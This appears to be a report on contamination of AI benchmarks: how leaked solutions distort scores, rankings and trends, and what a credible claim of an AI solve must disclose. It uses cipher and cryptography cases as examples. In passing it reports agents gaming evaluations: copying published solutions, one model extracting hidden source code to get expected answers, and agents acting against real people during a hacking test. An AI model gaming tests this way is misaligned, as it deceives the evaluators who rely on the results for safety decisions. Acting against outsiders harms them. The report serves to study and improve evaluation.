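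Two teams using the same model could solve a problem at about the same time without a leak. If the model succeeds in four out of five serious attempts, both teams will succeed about 64 per cent of the time. Timing is therefore also weak evidence of a leak in the Navier–Stokes dispute, although the two sides there did not use all the same models.

A shared model also makes the second result less informative than a second proof by an unconnected mathematician would be. The teams worked separately, but both runs drew on the same training, so they could have recalled the same paper or made the same mistake.

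Just before posting the paper, Ananth remembered seeing the model's first proposed construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier that year. The new contribution was the proof that it provides the stronger security that researchers wanted. The model may have found the construction in Broadbent's paper or reached it separately from the same earlier work. Determining which happened would require the transcript and the model's training cutoff. Ananth caught the match from memory, so a team less familiar with the field might have credited the model with inventing the construction.

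## How contamination changes scores, rankings and trends

A claim that an agent proved a famous theorem depends on where a single solution came from. A benchmark score is an average over hundreds of tasks, so the same amount of copying may raise it by 20 points or by almost nothing.

### How much a leak adds

Let *e* be the share of a benchmark's tasks on which the agent finds a published solution. On those tasks, let *u* be its success rate with the solution and *s* the success rate it would have had alone. On all the other tasks, its success rate is *r* in either case. The score with the leak is then

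(1 − e)r + eu,

and without the leak it is

(1 − e)r + es.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

inflation = e(u − s).

Suppose an agent finds solutions to a quarter of the tasks (e = 0.25) and passes 96 per cent of those tasks (u = 0.96). On an easy benchmark, it would have passed 85 per cent of them without the solutions, so the leak adds 0.25 × (0.96 − 0.85) = 0.0275, or about 3 percentage points, to its score. On a hard benchmark, it would have passed only 20 per cent of them, so the leak adds 0.25 × (0.96 − 0.20) = 0.19, or 19 points. The same exposure inflates the score more on the hard benchmark because the agent would otherwise have failed more of the tasks. Benchmark designers usually want tasks that current models fail, which makes their benchmarks more vulnerable to this inflation.

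Agents tend to search more when they are stuck, so *s* may be well below the agent's average success rate. In that case, the inflation is larger than an estimate based on that average. The inflation can also be negative if the pages mislead the agent.

Shao and colleagues calculate the equivalent of u − s for individual shortcuts. In five cases with a suitable comparison, the score with the shortcut was 0.447 to 1.00 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap of 1.00 came from a grader that gave full credit to an empty submission, which is a scoring fault and not contamination. The gap of 0.447 came from comparing scores on Frontier Science questions with and without access to the source papers. The inflation of a whole benchmark also depends on how often agents use the shortcut, so a gap of 1.00 on one task in a thousand would raise the overall score by 0.001.

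A tester who does not know *s* can still use *eu*, the share of all runs that passed with a found solution, as an upper limit on the inflation, because *s* cannot be below zero. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that this share was 0.3 per cent on Cybench and 0.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's past tests. The copying that CAISI detected therefore added at most 0.3 percentage points on Cybench and 0.1 on SWE-bench Verified, though copying that it missed may have added more.

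### Trends

If inflation is the same for an old model and a new one, the difference between their scores is still correct. If it grows, some of the apparent progress is extra copying:

apparent gain = gain without the leak + growth in inflation.

Jain gives ordinary and sealed scores on SWE-bench Multilingual for three successive Claude models at their highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Ordinary score | Sealed score | Difference in points |
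|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 Max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the ordinary score rose by 14.8 points and the sealed score by 6.0, so about 60 per cent of the apparent gain was missing from the sealed score. The missing share was larger between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, at three quarters, because the ordinary score rose by 6.4 points and the sealed score by 1.6.

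A better model solves more tasks alone, which raises *s* and should reduce the inflation. The inflation grew anyway, so Opus 4.8 probably found solutions much more often than Opus 4.6 did. If the tasks it looked up were of average difficulty for it, *s* was about 0.82, and it must have found solutions to at least half of the tasks to gain 9.1 points. If it looked up only tasks it could not solve alone, 9 per cent of the tasks would have been enough.

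Raising Opus 4.8's reasoning setting from "high" to "Max" also increased its ordinary score more than its sealed score, by 8.1 points compared with 2.8. A company deciding whether the extra reasoning is worth its price could reach opposite conclusions from the two figures. The leak made little difference to the comparison between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both at the "xhigh" setting. The ordinary score fell by 1.2 points from the first to the second, and the sealed score by 0.8. Testers therefore can't correct a trend by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

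Jain gives no margins of error. The benchmark has 300 tasks, and if each score came from one independent run, the 8.9-point growth in inflation between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 would have a standard error of about 4.4 points. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because all the scores come from the same tasks. Most scores also don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, which suggests they are averages over several runs. The seal may also have removed legitimate help that the newer model was better at using. The 60 per cent is therefore only a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from found solutions.

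Some measures of progress are far more sensitive to cheating than a percentage score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated in several ways, including extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considers none of the three figures robust.

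The first rule assumes that the model could not have done any of those tasks honestly (s = 0), and the second assumes that it could have done all of them (s = 1). On an ordinary benchmark, the choice of rule would change the score by at most the share of runs in which the model cheated. A time horizon can change much more because it depends heavily on the longest tasks, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of those tasks.

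### Rankings

Suppose two models find public solutions to the same quarter of a benchmark's tasks and use them equally well. The gap disappears on those tasks and stays the same on the rest, so an 8-point lead spread evenly over the benchmark shrinks to 6 points. Their ranking changes only if the weaker model finds more solutions or uses them better.

Luo and Peng's AcquaBench experiments compared the same questions with and without a planted answer, and found that planted answers could erase one model's lead over another. Without them, the larger of two Qwen2.5 models led the smaller by 5.0 points (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 10.2). With the correct answer available for every question, the difference was −0.6 points (−5.2 to 4.1). The larger model gained 11.3 points and the smaller one 16.9, because the larger had fewer failures to correct. The second interval includes zero, so the result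 does not show that the smaller model overtook the larger. The original lead was also only just distinguishable from zero.

Luo and Peng also tried to correct the contaminated scores. They removed each pass in which the agent had seen the planted answer and had failed the same question without it, which brought the lead back to 4.4 points. But this correction requires running the clean version, so a tester could report the clean scores instead.

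Jain's results include larger changes in rank. The study ranks 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting by their ordinary scores on SWE-bench Multilingual. Under the seal, Cursor's Composer 2.5 falls from 9th place to last, and Opus 4.6 Max rises from 15th to 8th although its score hardly changes. The top three keep their places. Some of the movement in the middle means little, because the sealed scores from 8th to 15th place span less than two points. Composer's fall is more informative because its score dropped by 7.5 points.

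Some ranking publishers have dropped a contaminated benchmark instead of trying to correct it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis stopped using SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Corrections too small to matter

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally reported 86.81 per cent on BrowseComp for a version in which several agents worked together. In March 2026 an improved detector flagged 11 of the agents' answers, some of which came from benchmark materials. Anthropic blocked the sources and reran the 11 problems. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell to 86.57 per cent.

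The formula reproduces this correction. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so *e* is 11/1,266. The agents passed all 11 with the leaks (u = 1) and eight without them (s = 8/11). The inflation is therefore 3/1,266, or 0.24 points. If Anthropic had counted all 11 as failures, it would have subtracted 0.87 points, more than three times as much.

Anthropic took this harsher approach with its best single-agent score, marking three flagged answers wrong without rerunning them. This lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. The true correction could be smaller, because the model might have answered some of the three correctly without the leaks. On Humanity's Last Exam, three newly flagged answers lowered the score from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent. None of these changes would alter a reasonable judgement of the model, but they cover only the cases that the first detector missed and the second caught,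 so they don't measure all the contamination on these benchmarks.

### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro needed much larger corrections, and not all of them lowered the scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that frontier models' scores on the benchmark rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and a separate group of software engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of the benchmark.

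Some of the faulty tests require details missing from the instructions, so they reject correct work and make scores too low. Others check only part of the requested feature, so they accept incomplete repairs and make scores too high.

Overly strict tests also make leaks look worse than they are. As on SWE-bench Verified, an agent that has the original repair is more likely to pass them, so *u* is high and *s* is low, however good the agent is at programming. Dan and colleagues found unstated requirements in 141 of the 731 tasks, and instructions that contradicted the tests in another 15. Some of the 14 points that Opus 4.8 Max lost in Cursor's sealed run on SWE-bench Pro may therefore reflect bad tests rather than a lack of ability.

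Two teams repaired the benchmark in 2026. One produced SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which Dan and colleagues describe as blocking code-hosting sites, hiding test files and revising 102 tasks. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 of its failures became passes. Ordinary variation between runs would produce similar numbers of each, so most of the lost passes had probably depended on a leak. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the model's score fell by about 23 percentage points.

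Dan and colleagues made the other version, SWE-Bench Pro V2. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours. To check a revised instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and kept the revision only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. In sealed runs on V2, scores range from 87.2 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 99.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

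These high scores come partly from repairs to the grading and the instructions. The old grader could not apply its tests if the agent had edited a file that the tests also changed, and 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 had failed for this reason alone. In another task, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The test required the name "Sample", but an agent that followed the instructions would report "Sample.app". No system had passed before the repair, but all five that Dan and colleagues checked passed once the instructions mentioned the shorter name.

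The V2 scores therefore can't show how much models have improved since the original benchmark, because the newer models were tested with different instructions, corrected grading and 89 fewer tasks. Measuring the effect of the repairs alone would require running one model on the original and repaired versions of the same 642 tasks.

Leaks can add very little to the best scores on V2. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of its 642 runs. But a model that solves 99.4 per cent of the tasks with the network sealed can gain at most 0.6 points from any leak, while Haiku 5.5 could gain up to 12.8. On a nearly solved benchmark, contamination mainly helps weaker models catch up. A leak could make a large difference on the 51 harder tasks that Dan and colleagues picked out, where sealed scores range from 52.9 to 98.0 per cent.

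### When the lower score is wrong

A corrected score can also be too low, because the seal removed tools the agent would normally have or because the tester counted every copied pass as a failure. Underestimates matter most in hacking tests, because developers and governments use the results to help decide what safeguards a model needs.

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave agents open internet access in its hacking tests because a capable human attacker would have it. A published attack is as useful against an unpatched server as a new one, and a test without internet access would miss that danger. A walkthrough for a practice puzzle is different because real targets don't come with one. The most realistic test would block only the puzzle's solutions and leave the rest of the web open, but agents often find copies that the tester overlooked. Open access is also risky,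 and after agents acted against real people and organisations during a test in July 2026, AISI decided that its testers must justify it each time instead of allowing it by default.

Counting every flagged pass as a failure can seriously underestimate a hacking tool's ability. In the audit by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 gets credit for only eight Cybench puzzles under that rule, although it passed 20 when told not to look up solutions.

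Overestimates cause problems too. OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions about safety and release, and warns that flawed results can misrepresent the case for a model's safety and distort research priorities. A company might choose a coding agent for its high score and then find that it does much worse on bugs with no published fix.

How strictly to treat a doubtful pass depends on which mistake would cost more. Let *p* be the probability that a model really has a dangerous ability. Safeguards are worth their cost if

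p × (cost of missing the ability) > (1 − p) × (cost of unnecessary safeguards).

If missing the ability would do nine times as much harm as adding unneeded safeguards, safeguards make sense whenever *p*, the probability that the agent has the ability, is above 10 per cent. Suppose an agent completes a difficult attack after reading a walkthrough, and the evaluator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it could have done so alone. The evaluator should not count the run as an independent solve when comparing models, but the run is still a good reason for safeguards.

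A sealed rerun can often narrow that uncertainty, but checking takes time. AISI manually reviews transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes to make sure cheating has not inflated the results. It says these reviews delay reliable results, and that cheating can invalidate an evaluation entirely. It also warns that faster model releases may leave outside evaluators too little time to check properly.

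## What a credible claim of a solve must show

Outsiders can check a claimed solve much faster if the claimant publishes the evidence along with the answer. Often the claimant doesn't. In his 2026 congress lecture, Tao observed that most of the evidence about AI and research mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom list the four gaps he identified:

- People announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
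- They often leave out the number of attempts and the computing cost.
- It is unclear how much human mathematicians guided the AI.
- It is often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

Nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems, so a reader can't tell whether the model in the announcement is better than its rivals or just the one somebody happened to use.

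Unreported failures don't make a correct proof wrong, but they matter to anyone who wants to predict how the model would do on the next problem. Human guidance and earlier literature matter even for a single result, because either may have supplied the decisive idea.

### The disclosure list

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the task and its rules | Original and repaired versions of a benchmark can give very different scores |
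| The model, its version and its training cutoff | The cutoff limits which published solutions it could have learned |
| Tools and network access | They determine what the agent could look up |
| All prompts and human help | A person may have chosen the method or passed on a tip |
| Every attempt, including failures and abandoned tasks | A success means less if it took 200 tries |
| The cost in money, tokens and time | Others can then compare models and judge whether to repeat the run |
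| The transcript | It shows what the agent read and what it had already worked out |
| A search for earlier solutions, with places and dates | The agent can copy only what exists |
| A control run | It shows whether the agent can succeed without the suspected source |

Failures are the easiest item to leave out, because they can go unreported without anyone deliberately hiding them. Suppose 100 people each give an agent a different old cipher, and it solves three. If the three people whose ciphers were solved write blog posts and the other 97 don't, every post may be accurate, but a reader who sees only the posts will badly overestimate the agent.

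Cost figures can also expose mistakes in the test itself. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed $300 per attempt, but they first calculated GPT-6 Astra's spending using another model's prices, which were about half as high. Astra's attempts therefore ran with nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt and removed one solve, which had cost $405, from the official score. At the corrected success rate of 3 per cent, a solve costs about $10,000. Astra eventually produced five solves, and all its attempts together cost more than $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom report the extra runs separately from the benchmark score.

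A claim must give the date of its search for earlier solutions because lists of unsolved problems now go out of date in weeks. Satoshi Tomokiyo keeps a well-known list of unsolved historical ciphers on his website, Cryptiana. He says in *'Mixed feelings' as AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (Kitson, 2026) that people using AI have cracked most of them since mid-September 2026.

### Rules that evaluators already use

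CAISI recommends that evaluators share their transcripts. SWE-bench, for example, keeps the logs of runs submitted to its leaderboard in a public repository. When users discovered that agents could read later fixes in the stored history, other people could use those logs to assess how much the leak had affected the rankings, which they could not have done from the scores alone without rerunning everything.

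CAISI also wants benchmark designers to document which tools and network access an agent should have, and to include in the task instructions all the rules they mean to enforce and no others. Evaluators then have to enforce those rules, or a model can raise its score by breaking them. Reviewers can find and discard runs with violations afterwards if there are few, but CAISI suggests adding an automated judge to fail those runs during scoring if violations are common. In CAISI's own tests, clearer rules also reduced false alarms from its transcript reviewers.

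Some organisers enforce rules of this kind. Terminal-Bench gives a score of zero to runs that found the solution online. This deals with lookup if someone checks the transcripts, but it doesn't deal with recall. ARC Prize's unpublished tasks protect against both, but outsiders can't inspect them.

### Grades of claim

A claimant who can't supply everything on the list can still make a weaker claim. The grades of claim below run from weakest to strongest.

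1. The output is correct. A proof checker, a set of tests or a careful reader has confirmed it.
2. No earlier solution is known. Someone has searched, and says where and when.
3. The agent did not look the solution up. A complete transcript, preferably with a separate log of network requests, shows no published solution.
4. The agent solved the task independently. The prompts show that no person supplied the solution, and the training cutoff or other tests make recall unlikely.
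5. The agent solved the task independently under controlled conditions. The organiser fixed the tasks, model, tools and budget in advance and reports every attempt.

Each grade includes the earlier ones, except that the second does not apply to benchmark claims, since most benchmark tasks have known solutions. The two conjectures that Astra resolved within budget on FrontierMath Erdős come close to the fifth grade. Most announcements of AI solves reach only the first or second.

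### The Cyphral Distich

On 31 August 2026 Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, announced that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a cipher by the 17th-century Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart. The cipher, called the Cyphral Distich, is two lines of 32 numbers at the end of his book *Logopandecteision* (1653). The journal *Notes and Queries* posed it as an open problem in 1899, and the cipher historian Klaus Schmeh included it in ScienceBlogs' *The top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (2017).

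*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) explains the rule. Just before the cipher, the book has 32 numbered petitions, which Urquhart calls Proquiritations. The first number in a line refers to the first petition, the second number to the second petition, and so on. The reader counts that many words into the petition and takes the first letter of the word reached. The first line begins 5, 3, so the fifth word of the first petition gives O and the third word of the second gives G. The second line starts again at the first petition.

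The first line then reads "O God uphold King Charls the Second and", and the second continues "make him the supreme ruler of this land". Urquhart was a committed Royalist, so the sentiment fits, but the numbers are better evidence. A wrong rule would produce more or less random initial letters. Even the commonest initial in English begins only about one word in six, so the chance of getting any particular 64-letter message is at most about (1/6)⁶⁴. There are many possible messages, of course. If English carries about two bits of information per letter, there are roughly 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸, sensible ones of that length. The chance of hitting any of them is then at most about

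3 × 10³⁸ × (1/6)⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹².

An agent could try a million wrong rules and still have only about five chances in a million of finding a readable message. This estimate is rough, but it could be far off without changing the conclusion. It also ignores the rhyme and the fact that both lines end exactly at the end of a word, which make a chance result even less likely. The rule also has almost nothing to adjust. Jaff mentions one exception, where the count works only if the Latin phrase "hinc inde" is a single word.

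Short stretches of readable text are much less convincing. In the comments on Schmeh's 2019 ScienceBlogs post about the cipher, a reader used the cipher's numbers to pick letters from a Latin motto printed below it and got "ars tenet", followed by near-nonsense. Others worked on that lead for months. A rhyme with no rule for deriving it from the cipher is not evidence of a solve. In 2023, someone posted a "solution" in the same thread that consisted of six verses about things like cheese, wine and naps.

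Fable also applied the idea to a longer Urquhart cipher, the Cyphral Octastich, whose 285 numbers accompany a book with 284 numbered pages. Each number counts words on the corresponding page. The result is another rhymed prayer for Charles II, except for nine letters that make no sense. This solution needed more adjustment. Forty-four of the 275 readable positions are one to three words off, which Fable attributes to the transcription it used. After position 158, every number refers to the page before the expected one.

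On the other 231, Urquhart had used the first word on the page that began with the letter he needed. That habit explains why small numbers are much more common than large ones, a pattern Schmeh noticed in 2019. He had guessed that the small numbers stood for letters and the large ones for whole words. The Distich also fits the new explanation, because its largest number, 70, gives the K of "King", and few English words begin with K.

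### Whether Fable solved it independently

The solution is therefore almost certainly correct. How Fable found it is less well documented. Fable had web access, and its report on the Octastich lists the 2019 ScienceBlogs thread among its sources. Nobody in that thread had found the rule. Jaff says that earlier solvers missed an easy clue, Urquhart's remark that no number is like "two and thirty", but one commenter in the thread quoted the remark in August 2019 and tried to use it for subtraction. If Fable read the thread before solving the Distich, it may have got a useful hint there, though the same remark is in Urquhart's book.

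Jaff's post also leaves unclear how the problem was chosen. He first writes that Vals AI gave Fable the Distich to solve. Later he writes that he asked Fable to solve some unsolved cipher, told it to avoid ones that were already solved or hard to verify, and steered it away from the most famous. In that account, Fable looked at several problems and gave up on those where it wasn't making progress before moving on to the Distich. If the second account is right, the 44 minutes and 176,000 tokens that Jaff reports may cover only the last cipher. He had also spent months trying other models without a verified solve. The success rate is therefore unknown, though this doesn't make the couplet less convincing.

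Jaff reports no interventions during the 44 minutes. He describes his prompts but doesn't reproduce them. They included encouragement and advice to read about Fable's mathematical successes. The post doesn't include a training cutoff or a transcript. The claim therefore gets the second grade. An independent solve is still the most likely explanation, because a cipher that had been publicly unsolved since 1899 probably had no solution to copy.

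Testers could easily run a control by giving a fresh copy of the model the numbers and the text of the book, with web access turned off, and repeating this ten times. Running the same test on older models would show whether they could already have solved it, as Jaff suspects some could.

### The dispute over the book

Vals AI used an 1834 Edinburgh edition of Urquhart's works. The security specialist Bruce Schneier mentioned the solve on his blog (*Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, 2026), and his readers raised two doubts. One reader linked to a purported refutation dated 1 September. Another quoted a then-unsourced Wikipedia passage saying that someone had inspected the British Library's copy of the 1653 book and found no cipher after the 32nd petition.

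The rule still works if the British Library's copy lacks the cipher. Whoever chose the numbers must have had the 32 petitions at hand, because a rule that ignored them would not have produced a couplet from their words. The doubt is about who chose the numbers and when. A missing cipher would not necessarily mean that it was added later, because copies of old books often differ. According to Fable's report, the Octastich is on a final set of leaves that the transcribed copy of that book lacks.

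Both doubts are easy to check. To refute the reading, a critic would have to show that the words don't fall where Fable says they do, which anyone can test by counting them in the 1834 edition. The Oxford Text Archive has a free transcription of Urquhart's 1653 book, made from the British Library copy. Applying the rule to that text would show whether the older wording gives the same 64 letters.

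### The Napoleon letter

A few weeks later, GPT-6 Astra decoded a letter that Napoleon had ordered in March 1809 to tell General Marmont, who was isolated in Dalmatia, where the French and allied armies stood. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave Astra one prompt and one image, and that the task took six hours.

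*Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026) acknowledges that part of the key was public before Astra started. The French cipher historian Daniel Tant had compiled a table of 33 letter values, which accounted for 435 of the letter's 1,300 signs. Astra took these values as given and worked out the other two thirds of the signs.

The table itself, ARCSI's *Code entre Eugène de Beauharnais et le Général Grammont*, also lists 29 whole words that the code could represent, such as "général", "vous" and "que", with blank spaces where their signs should be. Church also reports finding 29 word signs, and the five words he gives as examples are all on the list. The matching totals could be a coincidence, since two signs may stand for one word, but a solver with the list would know which words to look for. The table also gives the year as 1809, so part of Church's correction to the date, which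 a 1969 journal had got wrong, was already in print. It appeared under the name "Grammont", which may be why people searching for Marmont missed it. Cryptiana (2021) had linked to a reconstructed key, but for a different small Marmont cipher.

The rest of the work was substantial. Astra transcribed the signs from a small scan, then searched for a key by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and mostly keeps those that make the text look more like French. Because the search favors readable French, a readable result is weaker evidence than it is for the Distich. Church argues that a wrong key could not have produced a coherent text that also fits the history, and the arithmetic supports this. Giving a letter to each of about 120 unknown signs allows some 26¹²⁰ keys, so it takes about 560 bits of information to identify one. If the predictability of French supplies about three bits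 per letter, the 865 signs that Astra had to work out supply about 2,600 bits, far more than needed. The reading as a whole is therefore secure, although the letter assigned to a sign that occurs only once or twice could still be wrong.

Church has released the solution with a script that regenerates the reading, and he consulted Tomokiyo to verify it. The script lets others check the key, but it can't show how Astra found it. To learn how much Tant's table helped, someone could give Astra the same image without the table. For now, the accurate claim is that Astra completed a key whose first part a historian had published. No complete solution seems to have been available. Another solver who used AI had given up on the letter because he couldn't find the coded text, which had been in an online journal archive.

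### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a result that is easier to check than a solution to either cipher. Widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation, and some people suspected the agency had chosen them to create a backdoor. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, an internal Claude model worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

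The test is whether the generator produces the published seeds, which are far too long to match by luck. This takes less judgment than checking a cipher solution, where somebody has to decide whether the decoded text makes sense. Someone other than the claimant also confirmed the answer. There is some evidence against copying, too. The best-known lead was an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so an agent that relied on what people had written would have kept looking for the phrase. An overlooked public answer is also unlikely because a bounty had stood for three years. But Valsorda's reproduction confirms only the answer, not how the agent found it, and outsiders can't repeat the run because only Anthropic has the model.

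### Objections to full disclosure

Full disclosure takes time and money, and hobbyists have little of either, but small solves require only modest amounts. At GPT-6 Astra's public price of about $50 per million output tokens, the 176,000 tokens that Fable used would cost about $9, so ten control runs would cost less than $100, though Claude's price may differ. Repeating OpenAI's search for the Navier–Stokes proof would cost millions of dollars. When reruns are that expensive, the logs matter more, because they already exist and cost very little to store. An evaluator with thousands of transcripts can share a representative part instead of all of them, as CAISI suggests. A hobbyist who claims only that a decoding is correct needs to publish just the rule and the text.

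Companies have a better reason to object, because a transcript may reveal their prompts, the design of their harness or the reasoning of an unreleased model. When confidentiality prevents a company from sharing the transcript, CAISI recommends publishing the run's settings and the method used to review it for cheating. The company could also let an outside reviewer read the logs under a confidentiality agreement. A company that does neither may be acting reasonably, but it gives readers no further evidence, and they should grade the claim accordingly.

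The third objection is that disclosure puts new solutions online, where later agents can find them and later models can learn them. This matters a great deal for a benchmark that others will use again, but hardly at all for a famous puzzle like the Distich, which is now useless as a test because the announcement itself gave the answer away. CAISI advises giving out solution files only on request or protecting them against automated copying, and sharing transcripts for some tasks while keeping the rest hidden. Nobody can hide the proof of a famous conjecture this way, so Adamczewski and Bloom would drop resolved conjectures from later comparisons.
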